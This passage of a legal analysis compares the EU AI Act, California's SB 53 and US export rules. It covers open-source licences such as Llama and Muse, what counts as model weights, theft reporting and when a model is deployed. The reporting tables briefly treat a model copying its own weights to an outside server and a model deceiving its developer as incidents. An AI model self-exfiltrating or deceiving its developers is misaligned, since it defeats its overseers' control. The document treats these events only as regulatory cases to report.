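5. *No monetisation.* Does the provider forgo payment, in money or in kind, for all four of these rights?
6. *Public information.* Has the provider published the parameters, the architecture and information on usage? The last of these covers at least the model's input and output types, capabilities and limitations, and what a company needs in order to integrate it.

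According to the Commission, a licence fails the test if, for example, it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires a separate commercial licence for certain uses, or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. A model that a university restricts to researchers therefore fails, even if it is free.

The fifth question, about monetisation, covers more than charging a price. Offering a model free to academics and charging businesses counts. So does hosting it only on the provider's own website, if users must pay or see advertisements there. Collecting users' personal data also counts, unless the provider uses it strictly for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from it. A start-up can still publish its weights and sell optional support or a premium version, as long as the published model works without them.

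The argument for the exemption, that a model with public weights, architecture and usage information is already transparent, is only partly convincing. The provider of an exempt model does not have to document how it trained and tested the model or what the tests showed, and nobody can read those things from the weights. A firm that builds a medical assistant on the model could want that information and have no right to it under this part of the Act.

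### Real licences against the checklist

Meta released Muse Glimmer, which it distilled to 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially, on conditions such as keeping the notices. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the "clean" licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama ones. The model should qualify for the exemption if the usage information is adequate and the model has no systemic risk. To satisfy the Open Source Initiative, Meta would also have to publish the training code and a full account of the data.

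Llama 4, released in April 2025, is much harder to classify as open source. Meta's Hugging Face page for one of the models, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), reproduces the licence.

| Question | Muse Glimmer, Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Community License |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Yes | No; Meta grants no rights to people or companies based in the EU |
| Use | Yes | No; very large companies need Meta's permission |
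| Modification | Yes | Only for those who hold a licence |
| Redistribution | Yes | With conditions on naming and display |
| No monetisation | Yes | Doubtful, because Meta collects personal data |
| Public information | Probably | Probably |

A company needs Meta's permission to use a Llama model if its products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release, and Meta can refuse. For Llama 4, that month is March 2025. A company that had 650 million users then and has 900 million now can still use Llama 4 under the ordinary licence, but a company that was above 700 million then and has since fallen below it needs permission.

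Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) contains the same clause, and it was still on the company's developer site in August 2026. An engineer at a firm with ten thousand customers would reasonably ignore the clause. The Commission considers that such a limit disqualifies the licence for everybody, because the test concerns what the licence guarantees to anyone who wants the model.

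The EU exclusion is easy to miss because it is in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which the licence incorporates by reference, rather than in the licence itself. The licence names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the contracting party for users in the European Economic Area, which suggests that Europeans can accept it. The policy withholds the licence's rights to "any multimodal models included in Llama 4" from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Meta describes the whole Llama 4 collection as multimodal, meaning that the models handle more than one kind of input, such as text and images. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* (2025), the listing in Microsoft's model catalogue, repeats the exclusion but exempts end users.

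Meta's licence clause bars a German company from fine-tuning Llama 4, but it does not stop a Californian company from building a product on the model and selling it to Germans. It is unclear who would then count as the model's provider in the EU. The clause limits who may hold a licence but does not clearly rule out supply in the EU, so the Californian company could argue that Meta remains the provider.

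The naming conditions are less of a problem, but they go further than a copyright notice. Anyone who distributes a product containing Llama 4 must display "Built with Llama", and anyone who releases a model trained on Llama 4's outputs must give it a name that begins with "Llama". The Commission accepts conditions that ensure attribution, and a lawyer for Meta would argue that both conditions do this. That argument is weaker for the second condition, because the model being named may contain none of Llama 4's weights.

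To download the weights from Hugging Face, users must give their full legal name, date of birth and any organisation they belong to. Meta processes this information under its general privacy policy. The Commission would allow an identity check for security, but Meta would have to show that it uses the data for nothing else.

The Open Source Initiative would also reject Llama 4 because Meta discloses too little about its training data. Meta describes the data in a short paragraph that mentions public data, licensed data, Instagram posts and people's conversations with its assistant. OSAI Index (2025), a European project that compares how open different models are, found no data sheet for Llama 4 and recorded that the Initiative does not recognise the model's licence.

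The licence matters only if the model is not in the systemic-risk class. Llama 3.1 405B is presumed to be in that class, so even an Apache licence would not normally have exempted it. Llama 4 Scout has 17 billion active parameters and Meta trained it on about 40 trillion tokens, so the architecture method gives 6 × 1.7 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^13, or about 4.1 × 10^24 operations. The hardware method, using Meta's figure of 5 million hours on H100 chips and a utilisation of 50 per cent, gives 8.9 × 10^24. Both estimates are below the 10^25 threshold for that presumption, but the higher one is close enough that the compute used for fine-tuning and synthetic data could push it over.

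Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (October 2026) announced a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. Its new Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use it for free. Other developers presumably have to pay or ask permission, which the Commission would count as a restriction on use and probably as monetisation.

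The licence may make no difference. A model with 42 billion active parameters reaches 10^25 operations after about 40 trillion training tokens, the number Meta used for Scout. If Meta trained the new model on at least that many, its provider has the full set of duties whatever the licence.

### Limits on dangerous uses

The AI Act and the Open Source Initiative differ most sharply over safety. For example, a developer might release a model under a licence that is as permissive as Apache 2.0 except for one sentence that forbids using the model to design biological weapons.

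The Commission would probably accept a licence that restricts some uses for safety reasons. A licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but paragraph 84 of the Guidelines allows safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and rest on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users. Paragraph 80 is misleading on its own because it allows no restrictions except attribution and share-alike requirements.

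The Initiative's definition has no such exception. People must be free to use the system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", and the only licence condition the definition expressly allows is that modified versions stay under the same terms. Designing weapons is a purpose, so a licence that forbids it does not meet the definition. A defender of the Initiative's position would say that criminal law already forbids making such weapons, and that letting the developer decide which purposes are acceptable makes every user dependent on the developer's judgement. A safety lawyer would reply that a licence term gives the developer grounds to act against a misuser before a prosecutor does. The term itself is unlikely to deter anyone willing to build a biological weapon.

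Longer lists of forbidden uses are harder to justify under the Act. For example, Meta's policy for Llama 4 forbids spam and passing off the model's outputs as human work. Both are sensible to discourage, but spam does not obviously pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A provider that wants the exemption should keep its list short and record which significant risk each item addresses.

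### What a wrong label costs

A provider that loses the exemption has the same duties as any other provider of a general-purpose model. Meta would need to provide some documents and a contact point, but the work could burden a small developer that copied a clause from a Llama licence without thinking about it. The developer's business customers would become entitled to documentation that an exempt provider need not give them. A company that modifies an exempt model heavily enough to become a provider must meet the conditions itself to be exempt, so it cannot keep its own version private and rely on the original licence.

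Until this summer, a provider risked little by misjudging whether its model counted as open source. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on models began on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The extension to August 2027 for older models would cover Llama 4 if Meta placed it on the EU market, but not Muse Glimmer.

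No regulator or court appears to have penalised an AI developer for calling a model open source, and a case may not come soon. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of the Act's enforcement. For ordinary software, though, an American court has treated the label as a statement of fact that can be false. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against a company that had advertised a version of the Neo4j database as "free and open source" after removing a restriction on commercial use from the licence, which it had no right to do. A competitor of an AI developer could try the same argument, but it would first have to persuade a judge that "open source" has an equally settled meaning for models, and testimony from the forum members whom Lee and colleagues studied would do little to support that.

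In the United States, the word "open" has begun to matter even without "source" after it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that a government plan to review advanced models, with the companies' agreement, would exempt lower-cost "open" models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies, and added that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

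These descriptions do not cover the same models. An American open-weight model that was expensive to build would be exempt under Hess's description but perhaps not under the other, while a cheap French one might be exempt only under the other. "Lower-cost" could also refer to the cost of training or the price users pay. The review is voluntary, so a mistake has no legal penalty, but a company cannot tell from published text whether the government expects it to take part.

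### "Open-weight" and "published"

One option is to call a model "open-weight", which means only that its weights can be downloaded. An outsider can check this by trying to download them. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, used "open-weights" in a July 2024 blog post because the meaning of "open source" for AI was still in dispute. Meta now accurately describes Muse Spark Open as open-weight. The term does not describe the licence, however, so a company that reads it as "free to use in our product" can still make the same mistake.

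Rule-writers can also avoid both terms and test whether something is publicly available. US export regulations do not control technology or software that is "published", meaning that someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website counts, as does selling subscriptions that anyone can buy. These items are exempt because controlling something that any foreigner can already obtain would achieve little. The January 2025 export rule left out published weights for the same reason, and the general test has outlasted that rule.

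"Published" and the AI Act's exemption can give opposite answers for the same file:

| Release | "Published" in US export law? | Open source under the AI Act? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights on a public website, research use only | Probably | No |
| Weights that anyone can buy for $500 and pass on | Probably | No |
| Weights on a public website under Apache 2.0, with no information on usage | Yes | No |
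| Weights sent to ten customers under Apache 2.0 | No, unless someone posts them | No |
| Weights on a public website, with a ban on weapons use | Probably | Yes, if the other conditions hold |

Llama 4 is a harder case for the export test. An engineer would point out that the weights are on the internet and widely copied. A lawyer might notice that Meta requires personal details before download, gives no rights to Europeans or to the largest companies, and makes everyone who redistributes the model pass on the licence. It is arguable whether these are restrictions on "further dissemination", since copyright also restricts the copying of a book that anyone can buy, and the book still counts as published. The download form is a stronger reason to doubt that the model is published, because if Meta can turn applicants away, the official copy is not available to the whole public.

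The question has had no practical effect for Llama 4, because Scout's estimated training compute is far below the 2025 rule's 10^26 threshold. It would matter if officials brought back a control on weights and a company released a larger model through a similar form. The company could then legally count as an exporter each time it approved a foreign applicant, even while marketing the model as open.

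## Deciding what counts as model weights

Whether a company has published a model, lost it to theft or sent it abroad usually depends on what happened to the model's weights. Engineers use the word loosely. One may mean the final numbers used to serve customers, and another may mean every copy saved since training began. The legal definitions are short and differ from one another.

The AI Act's exemption for open source models refers to a model's "parameters, including the weights", but the Act defines neither word. This wording treats weights as one kind of parameter, as careful engineers do, since the biases in a layer are parameters too. California's SB 53 defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model" that training adjusts and that affects how the model turns inputs into outputs. Biases fit this definition, so they count as weights under that law. The Bureau of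 Industry and Security's January 2025 export rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), controlled parameters, which it defined as "any value learned during training" and described as "also known as model weights".

Biases are such a small share of a model that this difference rarely matters. Numbers that only the training process uses matter more. Adam, a common training method, keeps two running averages for every parameter and uses them to decide how far to move it at the next step. A checkpoint that lets engineers resume a run includes these averages, which can make it about three times as large as the model. They would help a thief continue the training, but the model doesn't use them to answer questions, so they fall outside SB 53's definition. They arguably fit "any value learned during training", although a lawyer could reply that they belong to the training program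 rather than the model.

### Six files tested against the definitions

The most useful EU text on weight theft is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the part of a voluntary code that covers models with systemic risk. Providers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor, but it does not define "associated assets".

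Suppose a company has trained a model with 10^11 parameters, using 2 × 10^26 operations, and has kept it private. The table shows whether each of six files connected with that model counts as model weights.

| File | EU Code | SB 53 | 2025 export rule, now rescinded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full weights | In | In | In |
| Quantised copy | In | Almost certainly in | In |
| Add-on file from fine-tuning | In, as weights or an associated asset | Probably in | Probably in |
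| Checkpoint saved after 6 × 10^25 operations | In | Out on a literal reading | Out |
| Small distilled imitation | Out | Out | Probably in |
| Training code | Unsettled | Out | Out |

The full weights take up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, and a 4-bit copy takes up 50. For weights produced abroad, a Bureau of Industry and Security note covered items modified through "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". This ruled out the strict reader's objection that the model never "learned" the values in a compressed copy because they were rounded after training. The entry for weights in general did not mention quantisation, but the objection would have been weak there too, because a compressed copy does most of what the original does. In January 2024 a compressed copy of an unreleased Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face, and users soon converted it into a format they could fine-tune.

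The add-on file comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little computing. Engineers leave the original grid of weights W unchanged and train two thin grids, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the add-on holds 320,000, or about 0.3 per cent as many. It does nothing without the original weights. SB 53 requires a weight to be "in" a frontier model. Once a company loads the add-on, the add-on's numbers help determine every answer, which is what the definition is meant to cover, though the company could argue that a file stored in a separate folder is not in the model.

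Putting a compute threshold in the definition of a weight can exclude the checkpoint. After 6 × 10^25 operations, the company is already a frontier developer because it intends to pass 10^26. But the model has not yet been trained with that much compute, so a thief who took the file would not literally have taken the weights of a frontier model. The European Commission treats the stages of a model's development as one model, so the checkpoint is covered. A provider could object that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. That argument would be awkward for a company that had signed the Code, which requires signatories to protect unreleased parameters.

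Someone who distills a private model into an imitation copies none of the private model's numbers, so nobody has accessed its weights. But under the export rule's one-tenth test for unpublished synthetic data, the private model's 2 × 10^26 operations could count towards the imitation's total and put even a tiny imitation over the threshold.

Training code does not count as model weights under any of the definitions. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it chose to control weights because architectures and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse engineer than new weights are to train. However, its security conditions required the same level of protection for "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training", which the code would reveal. The EU Code's treatment of training code depends on whether it is an "associated asset". Decryption keys fit that phrase more naturally,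 but a company that lost its training code would be taking a risk if it assumed the code was not covered.

### Access, transfer, exfiltration and release

Engineers use "exfiltration" to mean that data has left the company, but under the Code, access is enough. If an intruder gains permission to read the storage that holds a model's weights, keeps it for an hour, and leaves no sign of having copied anything, the security team would report that nobody exfiltrated the weights. The company's lawyer, following the Code's glossary, would have to report an exfiltration. A press release drafted by the security team could therefore contradict a regulatory report drafted by the lawyer.

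The term "unauthorised actor" is hard to apply when the person who leaked the file had permission to hold it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, attributed the 2024 leak to an employee of an early customer. That person may have been authorised to use the weights but not to post them. The Code's definition of insider threats includes accidental leaks as well as hostile staff, which suggests its drafters cared about where the weights ended up.

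In US export law, a "transfer" within a foreign country is a change in who uses an item or what it is used for. An Irish company that copies model weights between two of its own servers in Ireland has not made a transfer, but it would make one by giving the weights to another Irish company.

The Code protects "unreleased model parameters" and requires, among other things, encryption and a register of every device and location that stores them. The sensible reading is that parameters stay unreleased until outsiders can download them. An executive might think the requirements stop applying when the company launches the model, but a company that sells access through a website has released a service and kept the parameters, which are as valuable to a thief after the launch as before.

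The AI Act's exemption requires the provider to make the parameters publicly available. The Commission adds that they must be in a format that lets people use and modify the model. It is unsettled whether publishing only a 4-bit copy would qualify. People can run such a copy and fine-tune it to some extent, but the provider keeps the more precise parameters to itself.

### When a theft must be reported

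Under SB 53, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and their modification or exfiltration, but only if the event "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copies the complete weights and nobody gets hurt, the theft alone does not trigger a report. An injury might come years later, from a copy that nobody can trace back to the theft. Large developers must also describe in their safety frameworks how they protect unreleased weights, but this does not require them to report thefts.

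In the EU, signatories of the Code must send the Commission's AI Office an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning or reasonably suspecting that their model was involved. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

| Event | EU, for a signatory of the Code | California |
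| --- | --- | --- |
| An intruder copies the weights and nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days | No report |
| The model copies its own weights to an outside server | Report within 5 days | Only if someone is hurt, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| An intruder copies the weights and uses them in an attack that kills someone | Report within 5 days of learning of the theft | Report within 15 days |
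| An intruder reads staff messages and reaches no model files | Depends on whether the breach is serious and related to the model | No report |

Summaries can omit the case in which a model copies its own weights. In its list of deadlines, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, mentions "exfiltration of model weights", where the Code's wording is "(self-)exfiltration".

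A company that has not signed the Code could dispute the duty to report a theft. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists harms such as death, damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, but not theft. *Recital 115* describes incidents that "the development or use of the model causes", which does not obviously cover theft, and deals with cybersecurity separately. The Commission says in its 2025 Guidelines that a serious breach, including exfiltration of parameters, is relevant to the provider's other duties to manage risk and protect the model. The Guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree. Reporting is still safer, since the Commission can now impose fines.

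A breach that leaves the model weights untouched may still have to be reported. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems that held its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or law enforcement, and press reports revealed the break-in in July 2024. SB 53 would not require a report of the same event today. The Commission might expect one, because it counts cyberattacks as well as exfiltration, and what employees write about a model can be sensitive enough to make a breach serious.

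### The export rule's security clauses

The 2025 export rule set security conditions for approved data centre operators, and for companies from a list of allied countries that wanted to store controlled weights abroad under a licence exception. They had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to the weights "directly or indirectly". If the permitted rate was high enough to extract the weights in six months or less, the interface had to be narrow and well defined, such as a service for answering questions or for fine-tuning.

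The six-month test is stricter than it looks. Six months is about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds, so 200 gigabytes could leave at about 12,700 bytes per second. A token of English text takes about four bytes, and a chat service might send each user 50 tokens per second. About sixty simultaneous conversations would exceed that rate, or sixteen for the 4-bit copy. On this arithmetic the clause covered every commercial chat service, though a lawyer might have expected it to cover only unusually fast connections. Those services already use narrow interfaces, so the clause would have had more effect on internal tools, such as a shared file system that researchers use to move checkpoints.

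None of these conditions prevented "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code", so a company that had to secure its weights under the rule could still publish them at any time. The word "intentional" meant that a leak would not have ended the security duties. The separate exclusion for "published" weights did not include that word. If a thief had posted controlled weights on a file-sharing network, an engineer would have called them public, but the government would probably have disputed that the theft ended the export control. Commerce rescinded the rule before anyone had to settle the question.

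The conditions also allowed approved operators to let customers query a model remotely, since customers received answers and not weights. In June 2026, however, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. An engineer would say that Anthropic was exporting text, since no weights had to move, but the company's duties depended on whether "export" of a model includes use of a hosted one.

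### Fine-tuning through an interface

Many companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The customer uploads examples and the provider runs the training. The result is often an add-on file of numbers, shaped by those examples, that stays on the provider's servers. The customer gets a name to use when calling its version of the model, but usually cannot download the file.

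Duties under the EU rules depend on who modified the model. The European Commission decides this case by case and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. The provider can usually copy the add-on, secure it, or delete it when retiring the model, so by this factor the provider would count as the modifier. The one-third test would then not apply to the customer, however much training it ordered. The provider is also the natural party to report the theft if an intruder steals customers' add-on files.

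The opposing argument is that the customer chose the data and the purpose. A customer that uploads examples designed to remove a model's safeguards has arguably done more to change the model than the provider, which only ran the job. The Commission's wording allows this argument, since control "may be" an important factor and is not the only one.

Treating the provider as the modifier also raises a counting problem. Suppose a model took 9.5 × 10^24 operations to train, and 10,000 customers each order fine-tuning that uses 10^20. Adding all the fine-tuning would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^25 and create the presumption of systemic risk, but no single version has had more than 9.5001 × 10^24. The Commission treats all of a provider's later versions as one model, which favours adding the runs together. But its general rule is to count compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and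 one customer's fine-tuning adds nothing to another customer's version. The engineer's method of counting each version separately seems better, but the Guidelines do not settle the question.

The company that stores model weights does not always control them. If a customer downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on rented servers, the cloud company stores the result but the customer decides what happens to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security assumed the customer had this control in 2025, when it told cloud companies that helped certain foreign customers train controlled models to ask whether the customer meant to export the result. Control is harder to assign when a provider installs its model inside a customer's cloud account, where the customer can delete the fine-tuned weights but cannot read them. Each side then has some control, so the contract should state who may copy,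 delete and inspect the files, and who reports a theft.

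## Deciding whether a model has been deployed

In engineering, a model is deployed once it runs in production, meaning that people or programs rely on its output for real work. An engineer may therefore call a model deployed even if the company keeps the weights on its own servers and only its staff can use the model. Most legal duties depend instead on whether anyone outside the company has access, and under the AI Act it also matters whether that person is in the EU.

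### The legal terms

The AI Act's duties on models begin with "placing on the market", which is the first supply of a model, paid or free, for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". Examples in the European Commission's 2025 Guidelines include supply through a software library, a programming interface, a public download, a copy on a customer's own machines and a chatbot on a website. "Putting into service" is a separate trigger that applies only to AI systems. It covers supplying a system to its first user or "for own use in the Union".

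The AI Act's term "deployer" is the one most likely to mislead an American reader. It means a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Suppose a Californian laboratory opens a model to customers, a software firm builds a help-desk assistant on it, and a Spanish bank buys the assistant. Under SB 53 the laboratory deploys the model, but under the AI Act the bank is the deployer. If a compliance officer at the laboratory searched the Act for "deployer", the duties listed there would be the bank's. A laboratory whose Dublin staff use its own assistant, however, would be both provider and deployer. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) uses the verb in the European sense when it describes the transparency rules that have applied since 2 August 2026 to businesses "providing or deploying" certain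 AI systems.

In California, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model does not count. The definitions in Counsel Stack's copy also distinguish use from deployment, because a catastrophic risk can arise from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The law does not define "third party". It defines "affiliate" to add up a corporate group's revenue, but does not settle whether a laboratory deploys a model by giving it to a sister company. Separate companies are normally third parties to each other, so a cautious laboratory would treat this as deployment.

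*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these texts with New York's RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025. The bill defines deploying a system as releasing it or giving access to it outside the developer's custody.

| Text | Term | What counts | Does use by the maker's own staff count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
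| Engineers' usage | Deployment | Running in production | Yes |
| AI Act, for models | Placing on the market | First commercial supply in the EU | Disputed |
| AI Act, for systems | Putting into service | Supply to a first user, or own use in the EU | Probably, if the staff are in the EU |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Deploy | Making the model available to a third party | No, but separate duties cover internal use |
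| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Deploy | Release or access outside the developer's custody | No |

### One release, stage by stage

A hypothetical release shows how far apart the triggers can be. A Californian laboratory with $2 billion in revenue has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations and plans to sell it in Europe.

| Date | Stage | SB 53's public transparency report | AI Act duties on models |
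| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 January | Staff start using the model in their daily work | Not due | Disputed |
| 1 February | Ten outside testers look for dangerous abilities | Not due | Probably not yet in full |
| 1 March | Forty American companies receive a limited preview | Due | In force if one of them uses the model in the EU |
| 1 April | A free "experimental" version opens on a website worldwide | Already due | In force |
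| 1 May | Developers can pay for access through an interface | Already due | In force |
| 1 September | Anyone can download the weights | No new report if the model is unchanged | In force |

An engineer would date the deployment to 10 January, a Californian lawyer to 1 March and a European lawyer perhaps to 1 April. The laboratory had some duties before any of these dates. It became a frontier developer when training began, and it had to notify the Commission once it knew the model would pass 10^25 operations.

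The February testers are third parties, but SB 53's exception covers them because the laboratory gave them access primarily to evaluate the model. The AI Act likewise excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, notes that this exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. If one tester, a security company, began using the model to serve its clients and the laboratory allowed this, evaluation would soon stop being the primary purpose of its access.

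The March customers use the model for their own work, so the laboratory has deployed it in California's sense. The statute sets no minimum number of users, so one paying customer would have been enough. In the EU, the answer depends on where the customers work. An American company might let its Irish office use the preview, which could place the model on the EU market, because the Commission's examples of supply through an interface or on a customer's machines set no minimum number of users either. A laboratory that wants to stay off the EU market during a preview should therefore prohibit European use in the contract and block European access.

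Neither law has an exception for a release called "beta", "preview" or "experimental". The September download does not start a new count in California, because the model is neither new nor substantially modified. It is still probably the riskiest step, since users can now remove the safeguards and the laboratory cannot take the model back. SB 53 requires the laboratory to review its safeguards as part of a decision to deploy. The definition of "deploy" mentions copying and modification separately from use, so there is a fair argument that opening the weights is a new decision to deploy and needs its own review. In the EU, signatories of the Code of Practice must update their report on a model when they have reason to believe that its safety justification no longer holds. A laboratory whose justification relied on controlling access would find it hard to deny having such a reason once the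 weights are open.

### A preview for selected companies

Claude Mythos Preview was a borderline case of deployment in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, but gave it to 12 large American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to about 40 other organisations, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model. Politico spoke to officials at eight European cybersecurity agencies. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

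Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, said the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the market. Her explanation assumes that a preview for selected companies is not a release on the EU market. That may have been right if every partner used the model only in the United States, but several have large European operations, and 40 of the organisations were unnamed.

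CMS also considered whether the Act could apply through its rule on output used in the EU. The firm found it unclear whether that rule would cover someone outside the EU who used the model to hack software located in the EU. Even if it did, the rule concerns providers and deployers of AI systems, so it would not by itself create the Act's duties for models.

The firm also thought that Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion for research and testing. This is doubtful, because the partners were using the model for its intended work, finding and fixing flaws in real products. Anthropic more clearly deployed the model under California's definition, because the partners were third parties who used it. The company's published system card can serve as the transparency report.

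The Commission avoided the market question by relying on the Code of Practice. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that Anthropic had signed the Code and that it covers risks from a service that "may or may not be" offered in Europe, according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026). Kwon and Casper read the Code as applying only to models already within the Act's scope, so on their reading Anthropic's signature could not have brought in a model that the Act did not cover. The EU eventually gained access through negotiation rather than through the definitions, and by September its cybersecurity agency was testing the later Mythos 5, as AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported.

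### Whether the AI Act covers internal deployment

Internal deployment means that a company makes a model or system available for use only within the company. It may be permanent or a stage before release. OpenAI's staff, for example, could use GPT-4 for six months before the public could. Pistillo (2025) sets out the arguments for and against the EU AI Act covering internal deployment, and concludes that the Act covers most of it. He wrote the memorandum, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI.

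His case is strongest for AI systems, for which he finds four possible routes.

| Provision | Argument for covering internal use | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Providers putting systems into service | The definition includes a provider's own use in the EU | A company may have no staff in the EU |
| Providers placing systems on the market | EU guidance reads "commercial activity" as supply in a business-related context, and another EU regulation includes use in the trader's own business | It strains the ordinary meaning of "market" and leaves little difference from putting into service |
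| Deployers in the EU | A deployer is anyone who uses a system under its authority, which can include the system's maker | It reaches only deployers in the EU |
| Output used in the EU | Staff in Europe may use research results that an internal system produced elsewhere | Nobody has tested the argument |

Under these arguments, only the duties for systems apply, and those are light for many internal tools. A system that screens a laboratory's job applicants would be high-risk under the Act, but one that helps its engineers write code normally would not. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to general-purpose models, so the harder question is whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market.

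The text appears to favour the companies. The Act applies to providers who place general-purpose models on the market, and it uses the term "putting into service" only for systems. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

Pistillo answers with Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A laboratory's staff can do little with a model until somebody connects it to files, tools and computing power, which makes it part of a system. Almost any serious internal use would therefore bring the model under the Act. He adds that the opposite reading would oddly apply the Act to internal systems built on weak models but not to those built on the strongest.

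The same recital contains the best objection, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that this exclusion overrides the sentence about building a model into a system. If so, connecting a model to internal tools is not enough to make the duties apply.

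The Commission turned the exclusion into an example of what does count. A model is placed on the market if the company's internal use of it is essential to a product or service for third parties, or affects people's rights in the EU. The Decoder paraphrased this as a product or service "in the EU", but in the Commission's wording "in the Union" appears only after the part about people's rights. A company whose internal processes serve only American customers could still argue that the example doesn't cover it, because the example appears in a list of ways to enter the EU market.

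Some invented uses show where the test is clear and where it is not:

- *Checking every customer's request for signs of fraud.* If the service cannot run without this check, the model is on the market.
- *Ranking job applicants in Paris.* This affects people's rights, so the model is on the market.
- *Summarising staff meetings.* The company could serve its customers without it, so the model probably stays outside.
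- *Writing most of the code for a product.* An engineer might say that people could write the code more slowly, so the model is not essential. The Commission could answer that the company has reorganised itself around the model and could no longer maintain its product without it.
- *Designing the next model.* This may be essential to a future product, but it is not obviously essential to anything that the company sells today.

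The last two matter most in practice. Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI writes about 90 per cent of the company's code, as Kwon and Casper note. Among internal uses, safety researchers worry most about AI that designs its successors, which is also the use that the Commission's test fits worst.

A company might also rely on the Act's exemption for scientific research, which covers models and systems that a company has built and put into use specifically "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo considers the exemption narrow, because another recital contrasts scientific research with research aimed at products. To separate the two, he borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, which counts work as scientific if it is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. That regulation has different rules for work to develop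 a product or improve its manufacture. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers had deliberately given a hidden goal in order to study it. It would not cover an internal agent that improves the training of the company's commercial models.

The analogy can be challenged on both of its tests, scale and purpose. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific, as Pistillo acknowledges, and a general finding about how to train models may end up in a product years later. EU data protection law also has a broader definition of scientific research, which includes technological development and privately funded work. A court that adopted that definition might exempt much more of a laboratory's AI research. But the word "sole" would still exclude a general model that staff also use to answer customers' emails.

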